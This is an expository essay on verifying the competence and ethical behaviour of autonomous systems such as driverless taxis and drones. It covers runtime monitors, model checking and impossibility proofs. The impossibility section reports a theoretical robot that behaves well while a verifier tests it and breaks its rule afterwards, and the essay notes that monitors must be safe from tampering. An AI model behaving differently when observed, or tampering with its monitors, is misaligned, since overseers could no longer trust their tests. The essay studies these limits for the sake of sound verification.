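# Verifying competence and ethical behaviour in learned autonomous systems

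## What it means to verify competence and ethical behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and works out for itself how to reach it. Examples include driverless cars, survey drones and delivery robots. Their surroundings set them apart from ordinary automation. A robot on an assembly line may run all day without help, but its owners control everything it can encounter, so they can predict every decision it makes. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls such a robot automated and reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that make their own decisions in places nobody can fully predict, such as a public street.

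Many of these systems contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. In a driverless car, such a network typically turns camera images into a list of the things on the road. Engineers give the network many labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. Because the match is imperfect, the result is hard to check. *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, from the systems-engineering handbook SEBoK, warns that no AI system can be 100% accurate and that a slight change in the input can change its behaviour radically.

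People want a learned autonomous system to be competent and to respect ethical constraints. A competent system does its intended task reliably and well under stated conditions. (Some researchers call this "proficiency".) Ethical constraints are the legal and moral rules on what the system may do. Most are prohibitions, and some rank options by priority.

A driverless taxi in an American city must complete its trips without collisions, which is a matter of competence. It must also never pass a school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing and the folding stop sign on its side is out. Passing one then is illegal in every state, according to the federal road-safety agency NHTSA. The law has an obvious moral reason, since children getting on or off the bus often cross the street.

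### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. If engineers can write the requirements in mathematical notation, a logical proof may show that the system meets them. A proof can't do this for most complex systems. According to Leahy and colleagues, engineers usually either prove the requirement for a simplified model of the system or run many tests in a simulation. Both methods tell us about the real system only to the extent that the model or simulation resembles it.

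Validation means checking that the stated requirements are the right ones for the intended use. Even the school-bus rule needs this check, because it has changed over time. School Transportation News' *NHTSA releases report on nationwide illegal school bus passing laws* recounts that a model traffic code of 1934 let motorists pass a stopped school bus at a prudent speed of no more than 10 miles per hour. A taxi built to that requirement could pass verification and still break today's law. States also differ on whether a driver must stop for a bus on the far side of a divided highway. When NHTSA tested drivers' knowledge of the law, one scenario had a car following a bus on a four-lane road as the bus's yellow lights began to flash. In many states, the researchers could not determine the correct answer because the law addressed the case vaguely or not at all. In those states, a developer has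 to choose a rule for the case before anyone can verify that a taxi follows it.

Exceptions raise the same difficulty. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) observes that an autonomous system may have to break a legal rule to act ethically, for example to save a life. Verification then has to show that the system breaks rules only for justified ethical reasons. For a rule such as "never pass the bus", someone has to specify when passing is justified.

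Until recently, engineers rarely had to verify rules of this sort. The maker of an ordinary car ensures that its headlights are legal but leaves it to the driver to stop for a school bus. Leahy and colleagues argue that once the car makes such decisions, legal and ethical duties have to become functional requirements, which state what the machine must do in given circumstances. Engineers can then test whether the machine meets them, or prove that it does.

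### Doing the task well and not doing harm

The split between competence and ethical constraint has a close relative in a definition from defence analysis. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Department of Defense, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what they intend it to do.
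2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does not do undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably do employ it correctly.

The third condition is easy to forget. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes requires a human to take decisive action after hours of boredom. Humans are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, so the car is untrustworthy however well it otherwise drives. He also cites software that analyzes medical images. It helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics it raised costs without raising detection rates. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this difference. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

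Completing the trip falls under the first condition and not passing the school bus falls under the second. Collisions could fall under either, since a crash is undesirable. It makes more sense to count them as failures of competence, because driving well consists mostly of avoiding other vehicles, whereas a taxi can pass a school bus smoothly, arrive early and still have done wrong. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction. Its table of qualities called for in the literature has one row for functionality (carrying out tasks without fault and reaching the goal) and another for ethics.

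Competence and ethical behaviour are harder to separate inside the machine. Tate remarks that separate teams of specialists can look after a toaster's safety and performance, because mostly different factors affect each. In a self-driving car everything is coupled. Leahy and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". The car has to perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and execute the decision, and engineers describe and check each step differently. The school-bus rule involves the same steps. If low sun blinds the camera and the network misses the stop arm, the taxi drives past the bus even though its rules are correct. Obeying an ethical constraint therefore takes some competence too, and anyone who claims that one is easier to verify than the other has to state what they assume about perception.

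### The performance envelope

"The taxi is competent" is not yet a claim that anyone can check. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, insist that competence only makes sense for a given system in a given context, with outcomes that an evaluator compares against a standard. Their worked example is a self-driving doughnut truck that has to reach its customer before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. One can state the truck's competence loosely: it navigates city streets safely with heavy loads in hot, humid weather. Or one can state its limits: on this road network it avoids the gang over a range of 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. Only the second statement tells a dispatcher when to keep the truck at home. (Israelsen and colleagues use "competency" broadly enough to take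 in courtesy and police tickets, which belong with ethical constraints in the division above.)

The second kind of statement can be written mathematically. Let x be a full set of conditions: rainfall, light, taxi speed and traffic density. Let p(x) be the probability that the taxi completes a trip under those conditions without a collision. For a required probability r, the performance envelope is the set of all x for which p(x) > r.

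People set the level r. It may come from a customer, a company or a city. British law on self-driving vehicles calls for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

A developer also has to state the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, known as its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the engineering association SAE in defining this as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. ASAM, which writes standards for the car industry, gives the examples of a slow shuttle designed for fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system designed for a divided four-lane road in dry weather only.

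Verifying competence means showing that the entire declared design domain lies inside the envelope, which is a fact about the machine whether or not anyone knows it. A hole is a set of conditions inside the design domain where p(x) is r or below.

An average success rate can hide conditions in which a system often fails. Suppose the required rate is 99%, and the taxi succeeds on 99.9% of trips in ordinary conditions but only 60% in heavy rain at night. If one trip in a hundred takes place in heavy rain at night, the overall success rate is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 99.5%. The taxi meets the requirement on average but fails on four in ten of its trips in heavy rain at night. In a city where such trips are ten times as common, the same taxi's average would drop to about 95.9%. This is because the average depends on how often each condition occurs, which is not a property of the taxi,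 as well as on how well the taxi handles it.

Rarer failures are even harder to detect. If the taxi always fails under an unusual combination of conditions that occurs once in 10,000 trips, those failures lower its average success rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A test programme of a thousand ordinary trips has roughly a 90% chance of never including that combination. Engineers call this a corner case, meaning a rare condition or combination of conditions in which a system fails although it does well under similar ones.

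Testers can measure p(x) at a grid of points and interpolate between them if p(x) changes gently, so that slightly more rain makes the system only slightly less reliable. Learned components are not guaranteed to behave this way. A small change in conditions can cause a disproportionately large drop in performance (nonlinear degradation), and in the extreme case performance collapses abruptly between two neighbouring test points.

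The list of conditions is never complete. Israelsen and colleagues separate the factors that designers considered from those they did not, such as the effect of unusual weather on the truck's roadside sensors. An overheating processor could matter as well. Each measured p(x) averages over whatever the list omits, so a single grid point can hide conditions in which the system performs poorly.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

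Computer scientists also divide requirements into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The distinction affects what a test can show. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates it with a traffic light. The safety property is that two crossing roads never both have green, and anyone who sees two greens has seen a violation. The liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green, but a driver waiting at the light cannot tell whether it is slow or broken.

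Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally define safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies it. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

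"Never pass a school bus whose stop sign is out" is purely a safety property, because once the taxi passes the bus, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Complete the trip without a collision" combines a safety property (no collision before arrival) with a liveness property (the taxi eventually arrives). Without the liveness property, a taxi that never left the garage would satisfy both requirements.

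By Alpern and Schneider's definition, a competence requirement with a deadline is a safety property. If a taxi must arrive within forty minutes, for example, anyone can see at minute forty whether it has failed. Real transport tasks nearly always have some such limit, so we cannot explain the difference in difficulty between verifying competence and verifying ethical constraints by classing competence as liveness and ethical constraints as safety.

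A required success rate is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because their properties hold or fail for a single run and a single trip has no success rate. One drive past a stopped school bus is enough to show that a taxi has broken a rule never to pass one, but one failed trip doesn't show that it falls short of a required 99% success rate. Testing that requirement takes many trips under recorded conditions. The law may also replace "never" with a rate. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that, under the British test for self-driving vehicles, a vehicle drives legally if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Under such a test, the school-bus rule needs its own probability function, with rain and low sun among the inputs.

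### Which is harder to verify?

Many researchers expect competence to be harder to verify than ethical behaviour, roughly because a prohibition can be written as a rule and covered by a proof, while competence depends on learned parts that must work in more conditions than anyone can list. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that engineers may be able to formally verify a system's high-level behaviour if it acts by mathematically specified rules, but expects difficulty where the system learns, including where it learns its ethical principles. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) makes the same distinction within a single machine, where formal verification may be possible for the control module but verification of neural network perception would "necessarily be statistical".

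Chance and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They write that methods for checking functional correctness are relatively mature, whereas qualities such as fairness and beneficence still lack robust methods and metrics. Standards exist for correct driving, but ethical standards for a driverless car's decisions are missing or only just emerging. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Chance and colleagues are largely describing a shortage of agreed requirements, which is a problem for validation. The other view assumes the requirement is settled and concerns how hard it is to show that the machine meets it. Someone has already written most of the requirement for the school bus, but nobody has written one for "treat passengers fairly", so the claim that ethics is easier to verify has little support there.

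Several kinds of evidence can help verify a system's competence and ethical behaviour. Theoretical arguments address what any amount of testing could establish. Formal proofs cover decision rules and, within limits, neural networks. Controlled trials vary the conditions and measure how far performance falls, while simulations let engineers search for rare failures or score a system's ethical conduct without putting anyone at risk. Crash records and accident investigations, some of them about driverless cars and school buses, show what deployed systems did. After release, evidence also comes from systems that estimate their own competence and from runtime monitors, separate components that watch a system at work and block an action or switch to a fallback. Tests of language-model agents, in which a language model chooses each step, extend the evidence beyond vehicles. No single kind is likely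 to be enough. For example, Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways, and note that confirming it with real-world data would mean running unverified cars for a long time. Developers therefore combine sources, often in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

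## Theoretical arguments that competence is harder to verify

Hardly anyone states and defends the general claim that competence is harder to verify than ethical behaviour. People assemble it from separate arguments, most of them made about other subjects, such as computer security, satellite control or weapons testing. The arguments rest on real differences between requirements, but it is less clear that those differences separate competence requirements from ethical ones.

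### What a monitor can enforce

One way to keep a machine from doing something prohibited is to halt it just before it does. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) derives a limit on what this method can achieve. In the paper, a monitor watches a program step by step and halts it if the next step would break the policy. The monitor has access to what the program has done so far, but not to what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

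The limit follows from what the monitor knows:

1. The monitor sees one run at a time, so the policy has to be a condition that each run meets or fails by itself.
2. Suppose a run breaks the policy so far, but later steps could put it right. The monitor can't wait for them, because the program might stop first. It has to reject the run now, and with it every possible continuation.
3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

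A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. Monitors that can only halt a program therefore enforce safety properties and nothing else.

Schneider describes his monitors as automata, simple machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of them prevents a program from sending messages after it has read a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it halts the program at any attempt to send. The school-bus rule also needs only two states. When a bus ahead puts out its stop arm, the monitor enters a state in which it blocks passing, and it leaves that state when the arm folds back. An engineer can check both states completely without knowing how the taxi's neural networks work, and the rule then holds whatever the networks output, as long as the monitor's inputs are correct.

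A monitor can't guarantee competence in the same way. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service and the policy forbids the seller to do anything else before providing it. A monitor can enforce that policy, but the seller may still stop and keep the money. Guaranteed service after payment is not a safety property. Similarly, a monitor can block a taxi's wrong turns but can't make the taxi arrive.

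Schneider shows that a monitor can't enforce a deadline either, even though "arrive within forty minutes" is a safety property, as the previous section explained. Time keeps passing after a monitor halts a program, so halting a late taxi at minute thirty-nine only makes the violation certain. A required success rate is even harder to enforce, because it isn't a condition on single runs.

A halting monitor can't enforce some ethical constraints for the same reason it can't enforce a success rate. Schneider's example is a ban on leaking information. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on how the output would have changed if the secret had been different. Similarly, checking a rule that a taxi company must not serve one district worse than another requires comparing many trips, because no single trip breaks the rule.

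The obvious objection is that a taxi that never leaves the garage violates no prohibition. Schneider acknowledges the underlying problem. Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor may enforce a policy by enforcing a much stricter one, even one that forbids everything. For the same reason, two halting monitors working together enforce both of their policies, which makes prohibitions easy to combine. But each extra monitor can also halt trips that would have gone well, so success rates are harder to combine, and someone has to measure how often the monitors intervene.

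A more capable monitor might supply competence. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can withhold a series of actions, let the program continue as if they had happened, and release them once the whole series proves acceptable. It can enforce some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program that does anything at all must eventually record an audit.

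However, the technique only works for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues mention email as an exception, because a monitor can't simulate sending a message and wait for the reply before actually sending it. Almost all driving actions have the same problem. A monitor can't delay a left turn until the outcome of the trip is known. It could insert actions of its own, such as steering to the kerb, but then the monitor would be driving and somebody would have to verify its competence.

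A monitor cannot always enforce even a simple prohibition. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can prevent the taxi from accelerating, but it can only observe the bus's stop arm. If the arm comes out when the taxi is already alongside, it is too late to prevent the violation by stopping the taxi.

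The monitor also depends on complete and correct input. Schneider warns that his rule against sending messages works only if the automaton's "send" covers every way of sending one, including those deep in the program. The taxi's monitor gets its input, "bus ahead, arm out", from a neural network. If the network misses the bus, the monitor stays in the wrong state and lets the taxi through.

### From outcomes to beliefs

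Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, deal with unreliable information by changing the requirement. They study machines in which a program called a rational agent makes the high-level decisions and a conventional control system carries them out. Their examples are search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's adaptive cruise control. The agent has explicit goals, plans and beliefs. A belief is a statement the program treats as true, such as "the bus ahead has its arm out", though it may be false.

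The usual safety requirement for a whole system is

□ ¬bad

where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". Nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B<sub>agent</sub> ¬bad

where B<sub>agent</sub> means "the agent believes that". They paraphrase the formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". (Strictly, the formula demands more, because an agent with no opinion either way would satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula.) They treat goals in the same way. With ◇ for "at some future moment", the requirement ◇ good becomes ◇ B<sub>agent</sub> good.

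Checking the original requirement takes a model of the streets, the weather and everyone in them, where an action usually has infinitely many possible effects. Engineers can check the new one using only the agent's program. They work out which perceptions the program can receive, and a model checker, a tool that explores all possible executions, tries every combination. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give 1,024 combinations at each step, which a computer can easily handle. The engineers don't have to guess how the world behaves, because the check covers whatever information arrives. They leave the effect of braking on the car to a separate analysis of the control system. A successful check shows that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Dennis and colleagues say that such guarantees concern the system's decisions and not their external effects.

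Judging a system's choices by the information it had suits ethics because people commonly judge each other this way. They would judge a driver who passed a school bus because a parked lorry hid the stop arm differently from one who saw the arm and kept going. Dennis and colleagues consider their approach particularly useful for asking whether an agent would make the same decision as a human operator given the same sensor information.

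Proving what a system believes is not enough to show that it is competent. An engineer could prove that an autonomous taxi eventually believes it has arrived, but the taxi could still have taken its passenger to the wrong town. The formulas for safety and goals have the same form, so the asymmetry comes from what people accept as success rather than from the logic.

For the school-bus rule, people also care about outcomes, and here a guarantee about beliefs can fail badly. Let m be the probability that the detector misses a stopped bus, and let q be the probability that the taxi passes a bus it has detected. If the taxi passes every bus it misses, the probability of a violation at each encounter is

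m + (1 − m)q

A formal proof about the agent can reduce q to zero, but it does not change m. Suppose the detector misses 1 stopped bus in 10,000 and a fleet meets a million of them. The taxis will break the verified rule about 100 times, even though the agent follows it whenever the detector reports a stopped bus.

The total would probably fall between 80 and 120 if the misses were independent of one another, which is doubtful. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a US Institute for Defense Analyses paper, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time. For example, many of the hundred violations might happen at the same bus stop on bright winter mornings, with a different taxi each time.

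Verifying the outcome therefore means verifying the detector. Suppose a city will accept one violation per million encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is that low, testers would need about three million representative encounters without a miss. (If the miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 0.05 when n is roughly 3/m.) This tests competence at perception, although the requirement behind it is ethical.

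The proof about beliefs can still help investigators after something goes wrong. Sparrow and colleagues stress that when an autonomous machine misbehaves, investigators don't know at first whether it perceived the scene wrongly, reasoned badly or selected a poor action. If engineers have already proved that the agent never chooses to pass a bus it believes is stopped with its stop arm out, investigators can concentrate on the other parts of the taxi.

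### Rules that engineers can write down

Verification needs a statement of what to verify, and the school-bus rule has one. For every moment t,

(bus(t) ∧ arm_out(t)) → ¬pass(t)

The rule that a driverless taxi must not pass a school bus with its stop arm out can be written as a formula. There is no comparable formula for recognising a pedestrian, so developers train a network on labelled images. Testing the network against such labels measures only how often it agrees with people on the images tested.

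It is easy to underrate the task because humans do it without effort. A person looks at a street and sees who is there. A machine, as Sparrow and colleagues point out, has to decide whether a sensor input indicates an entity at all, what kind of entity it is and how many there are, and developers have to program or train each of those decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes the result of such training as practically a black box. It works most of the time, but nobody can be sure that it will work in a given case, so certifying it against a requirement is hard. (Proofs about neural networks do exist, but for much narrower specifications than "recognises pedestrians".)

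This argument is right about perception, but it doesn't quite support the conclusion people draw from it, because obeying the school-bus rule takes perception too. Writing the rule down doesn't define "bus" or "arm_out". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* similarly says that the black-box problem arises whether developers use learning for the ethical decisions themselves or only for lower-level parts.

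The argument distinguishes written components from learned ones, and some competences come from written components. Anti-lock brakes, for example, pump according to how a simple sensor reading compares with a threshold. Sparrow and colleagues say that such capabilities generally pose no new problems for testing. Engineers can also use mathematical methods to analyse the feedback controllers that keep a vehicle on course.

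Ethical preferences can also be learned, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a system that learns them from dilemmas. Each training case compares two actions, one more ethical than the other, and uses whole numbers to represent how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. A principle learned this way still needs checking against cases outside the training set, as a pedestrian detector does.

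Many ethical requirements are also hard to write down. General guidelines are abstract, and according to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, programmers can implement a term only by restricting it, preferably to one clear interpretation. The paper mentions a plan by Germany's transport ministry for a basic ethical policy under which cars should damage property rather than injure people and must not classify people by size or age. The policy as stated doesn't settle whether a car must wreck a parked van to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of bruising a cyclist, so whoever writes the code has to decide.

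Duties to rescue don't fit the picture of ethics as prohibition. Take the duty "if someone lies injured in the road, get help". As a formula it is

□ (injured → ◇ help)

which means that every injury is eventually followed by help. This is a liveness property, and a two-minute limit would turn it into a safety property that a halting monitor can't enforce, like the forty-minute trip. The taxi that never leaves the garage, which keeps every prohibition, fails this duty whenever it could have helped. Fulfilling the duty also takes skill: the taxi has to notice the person, recognise an injury and do something useful about it.

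Judgements of proportionality are harder still. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but it gives no number for "excessive". Even if a government chose a number k and had the rule "harm ≤ k × advantage" programmed into a drone, the drone would have to forecast both quantities for a particular place and time. Verifying that it obeys the rule would require verifying that it forecasts well under conditions that nobody can list in advance. So if ethics is easier to specify than competence, this is mainly true of prohibitions and fixed priorities whose terms a machine can recognise.

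### Success rates under open-ended conditions

The remaining argument is based on the number of possible situations. Suppose testers describe a taxi's surroundings by twenty factors, such as rain, light and traffic density, each with five levels. That gives 5<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran one trip per second would need three million years to try each of them once. For the machines that Sparrow and colleagues consider, the number also grows with the contents of memory, the mission and the available courses of action. They conclude that testing even a representative sample is impossible.

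That conclusion may sound too strong. Pollsters question a thousand people and learn a good deal about millions. Polling works because the pollster can draw at random from a known population, however, and a tester usually can't. Write the taxi's overall success rate as

S = Σ D(x) p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of success under conditions x, as before, and D(x) is the share of trips that take place under those conditions. Estimating S from a sample of trips means choosing the conditions according to D. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown, even without an adversary. (An enemy who studies a military drone will look for the conditions in which p(x) is lowest.)

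Because performance degrades nonlinearly, testers cannot interpolate between the conditions they have tested. If a system keeps learning after release, even the states it could reach are hard to predict.

Sparrow and colleagues note that the US military fields systems containing explosives and similar materials after analyses put the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Nobody could establish such figures by testing alone. For autonomous machines, they recommend searching for problem areas instead of sampling evenly, and building instruments that show how the machine reached a decision.

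The paper's argument is about the quality of machine decisions in general and doesn't contrast competence with ethics. If a city judges compliance with the school-bus rule by what happens in the street, the rate of violations is Σ D(x) v(x), where v(x) is the probability of a violation under conditions x. D is just as unknown as before, and v can change as abruptly as p.

Prohibitions still differ from competence in one way, which is that developers can often choose which way to err. Suppose a taxi's detector misses 1 stopped bus in 10,000 and mistakes 1 lorry in 1,000 for a stopped bus. Its developers might make it more sensitive, so that it misses only 1 bus in 100,000 but stops for 1 lorry in 20. The taxi would then follow the rule against driving into stopped buses more reliably, but it would drive worse. Developers have no such choice with competence, because stopping for lorries and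 driving into buses both count against it.

The advantage depends on the taxi having something harmless to do when in doubt. Stopping is usually harmless on a quiet street, but in fast traffic it can cause a crash, and if an ambulance is trying to get past, stopping may violate another duty.

### Impossibility results

The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann have proved that, under certain assumptions, no general method can verify ethical behaviour in robots. This at first seems to contradict the view that ethical behaviour is easier to verify than competence.

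Their proofs build on classical results about computer programs. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, and no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Rice's theorem extends this result to every "non-trivial" property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, because a robot's program runs indefinitely, reacts to its surroundings and must produce each action in limited time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) therefore prove a separate version for robots in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*.

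They describe a robot's behaviour as the set of all infinite streams of sensor readings and actions that it could generate. A robot satisfies a requirement if every one of those streams does. The main assumptions are these:

- The requirement is non-trivial: some robots satisfy it and others don't.
- The requirement is "regular". A period of idling beforehand never excuses a violation, and if idling forever is a violation, no earlier activity makes up for it.
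- A robot can run any computation in the background, or have an outside computer run it, without a fixed limit on memory.
- Engineers can combine any robot's program with a program that idles.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm could decide, for every taxi program, whether the taxi will always obey the school-bus rule. Take any program e and build a taxi that stands still while it runs e in the background, a few steps at a time. If e ever stops, the taxi switches to a driving program that is known to pass school buses in some circumstances. This taxi can break the rule if and only if e stops, so the algorithm could be used to determine whether e stops. No algorithm can determine that for every program, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

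A different construction covers requirements that an idle robot violates, such as "keep completing trips". This time the taxi drives well while e runs and stands still forever if e stops, so it fails exactly when e stops. The theorem thus applies to a requirement of competence just as it does to a prohibition, and it gives no reason to think either of them harder to verify. (It doesn't cover "eventually complete one trip". Idling forever violates that requirement, but an earlier arrival would make up for it, so the requirement isn't regular.)

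Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that reads a robot's program and then tests the robot for a while. They assume that the verifier must eventually answer yes or no, and that the robot has access to the verifier's progress. A robot can then behave well during the test and break the rule afterwards only if the answer is yes, so either answer is wrong. The proof doesn't assume that robots can run every possible computation.

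*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) uses a similar argument for robots that send each other instructions. If a module could always determine correctly whether the instruction a robot is about to send is ethical, a robot could run that module on its own case and then send whichever instruction makes the answer wrong. This works even for robots with limited memory. None of the proofs depends on learning, so they also apply to robots programmed entirely by hand.

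The proofs rule out a single method that gives a correct yes or no for every robot the model allows. Engineers may still be able to verify a particular taxi, just as programmers prove things about particular programs despite Rice's theorem. The proofs also don't rule out a method that may answer "can't tell", and a regulator could refuse a licence to any taxi that gets that answer. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's halting-problem proof needs unlimited memory, which they concede is too strong an assumption in practice. If finite automata can describe both the robot and the requirement, an algorithm can decide whether the robot complies, although the calculation may take far too long to carry out.

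Wiedermann and van Leeuwen go further and say that their results rule out "ethical governors", components that keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates. That seems to claim too much. A halting monitor only has to recognise and block a taxi's attempt to pass a school bus, not predict whether the taxi will ever make one. In the earlier example of a taxi that waits for program e to stop, no general method can tell in advance whether such a taxi will ever try to pass a bus, but a working monitor will block the attempt if it does. Ligatti and colleagues cite a supporting result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett, which shows that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more properties than analysis before the run can.

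The robot must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and the forbidden act must be recognisable when the robot attempts it. Passing a school bus is recognisable if perception works, but the harm from an instruction may depend on what another robot does with it an hour later, which a monitor cannot recognise when the instruction is given. Pessimism about governors is more justified in cases like that.

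Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may run, or avoiding the need to know any non-trivial property of those programs. Dennis and colleagues in effect limit the programs, by giving the decisions to an agent with explicit beliefs and plans and keeping that agent simple enough for a model checker to explore.

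## Formal proofs about ethical decision-making

Researchers have proved that a few experimental robots and drones follow a stated set of ethical rules when choosing among their options. The proofs apply to symbolic decision-makers, which are programs built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, like the rational agents in the previous section. They cover only the choice and assume that the information behind it is correct.

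### Ethics in a separate component

Nobody can check every possible run of a whole robot, so it helps to put the ethical decisions in a component small enough to check. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe an early example, the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons in 2009. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks:

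1. It intercepts any proposal that involves lethal force.
2. It collects information about the situation and puts it into logical form.
3. It compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions and obligations and vetoes the proposal if it breaks any of them.
4. If the proposal passes, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It then looks for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to neutralise the target with as little of that damage as possible.

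The third step applies written rules, so it suits formal proof, but the fourth requires forecasts and the second requires the weapon to identify its target. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target discrimination was a major assumption of their research, and their test scenarios supplied the relevant facts in advance.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), favour a separate ethical component because engineers can verify it independently of the rest of the robot. They add that the component must be able to propose actions as well as judge those proposed by other software, because a duty to rescue may call for an action that the other software never proposes.

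### How a model checker examines an agent

In each cycle, a symbolic agent takes in new information and stores it as beliefs, selects a plan that fits its beliefs and goals, and carries out the next step of the plan.

As the previous section explained, a model checker tries every combination of information that such an agent could receive. It first runs the agent with one set of information. When the run ends, or reaches a state that the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last point at which information came in and supplies a different set. It continues until it has tried every set at every such point. If the agent violates the required property in any run, the checker reports that run.

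Most of the proofs in this section used a model checker called AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that, for agents written in a suitable language, AJPF checks the program that the robot will actually run. The check happens before the robot goes into operation, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

Suppose a driverless taxi's brakes fail as it approaches a stopped school bus. It can steer left, past the bus, or right, onto the pavement. Its agent has three rules, the most important first:

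1. Do not hit a person.
2. Do not pass a stopped school bus.
3. Do not damage property.

Other software tells the agent which rules each option would break. That makes six yes-or-no answers, or 64 combinations. The agent should compare the two options on rule 1 and go on to the next rule only if they tie. One property to check is

□ ((B chosen(right) ∧ B hits_person(right)) → B hits_person(left))

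where B again stands for the agent's beliefs. In words, the agent never chooses to steer right into a person unless it believes that steering left would hit a person too. A second property says the same with left and right exchanged.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly makes the agent choose the option that breaks the fewest rules, using the rules' order only to settle ties. Both properties still hold in 62 of the 64 combinations. A tester who tried ten combinations at random would have a 73% chance of missing the mistake, but a model checker is certain to find it. In one of the two failures, a pedestrian is on the pavement to the right and a parked car is beside the bus on the left. Steering left would break two rules and steering right only one, so the agent steers into the pedestrian.

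The other failure requires the taxi to pass the bus by steering right and not left, which is impossible on this road. The model checker tries every combination, with no constraints on which can occur, so it reports false alarms like this one.

### An agent that may break its rules

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents an agent called ETHAN, which controls an unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, ETHAN uses plans that its designers assume are ethical and have been verified against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the one it tried isn't working, it requests new plans from separate planning software, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate.

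Unlike Arkin's governor, ETHAN can choose a plan that breaks a rule. This matters in emergencies, when every option may be bad and a component that vetoed them all would leave the aircraft without a plan. ETHAN ranks each concern, with higher numbers for more serious violations, and prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations each has at that rank, then at each lower rank in turn.

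One of the test scenarios, which the researchers derived from discussions with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot, has the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left off the runway | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right off the runway | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a member of staff (3) | 3 |
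| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft crossing the runway (4) | 4 |

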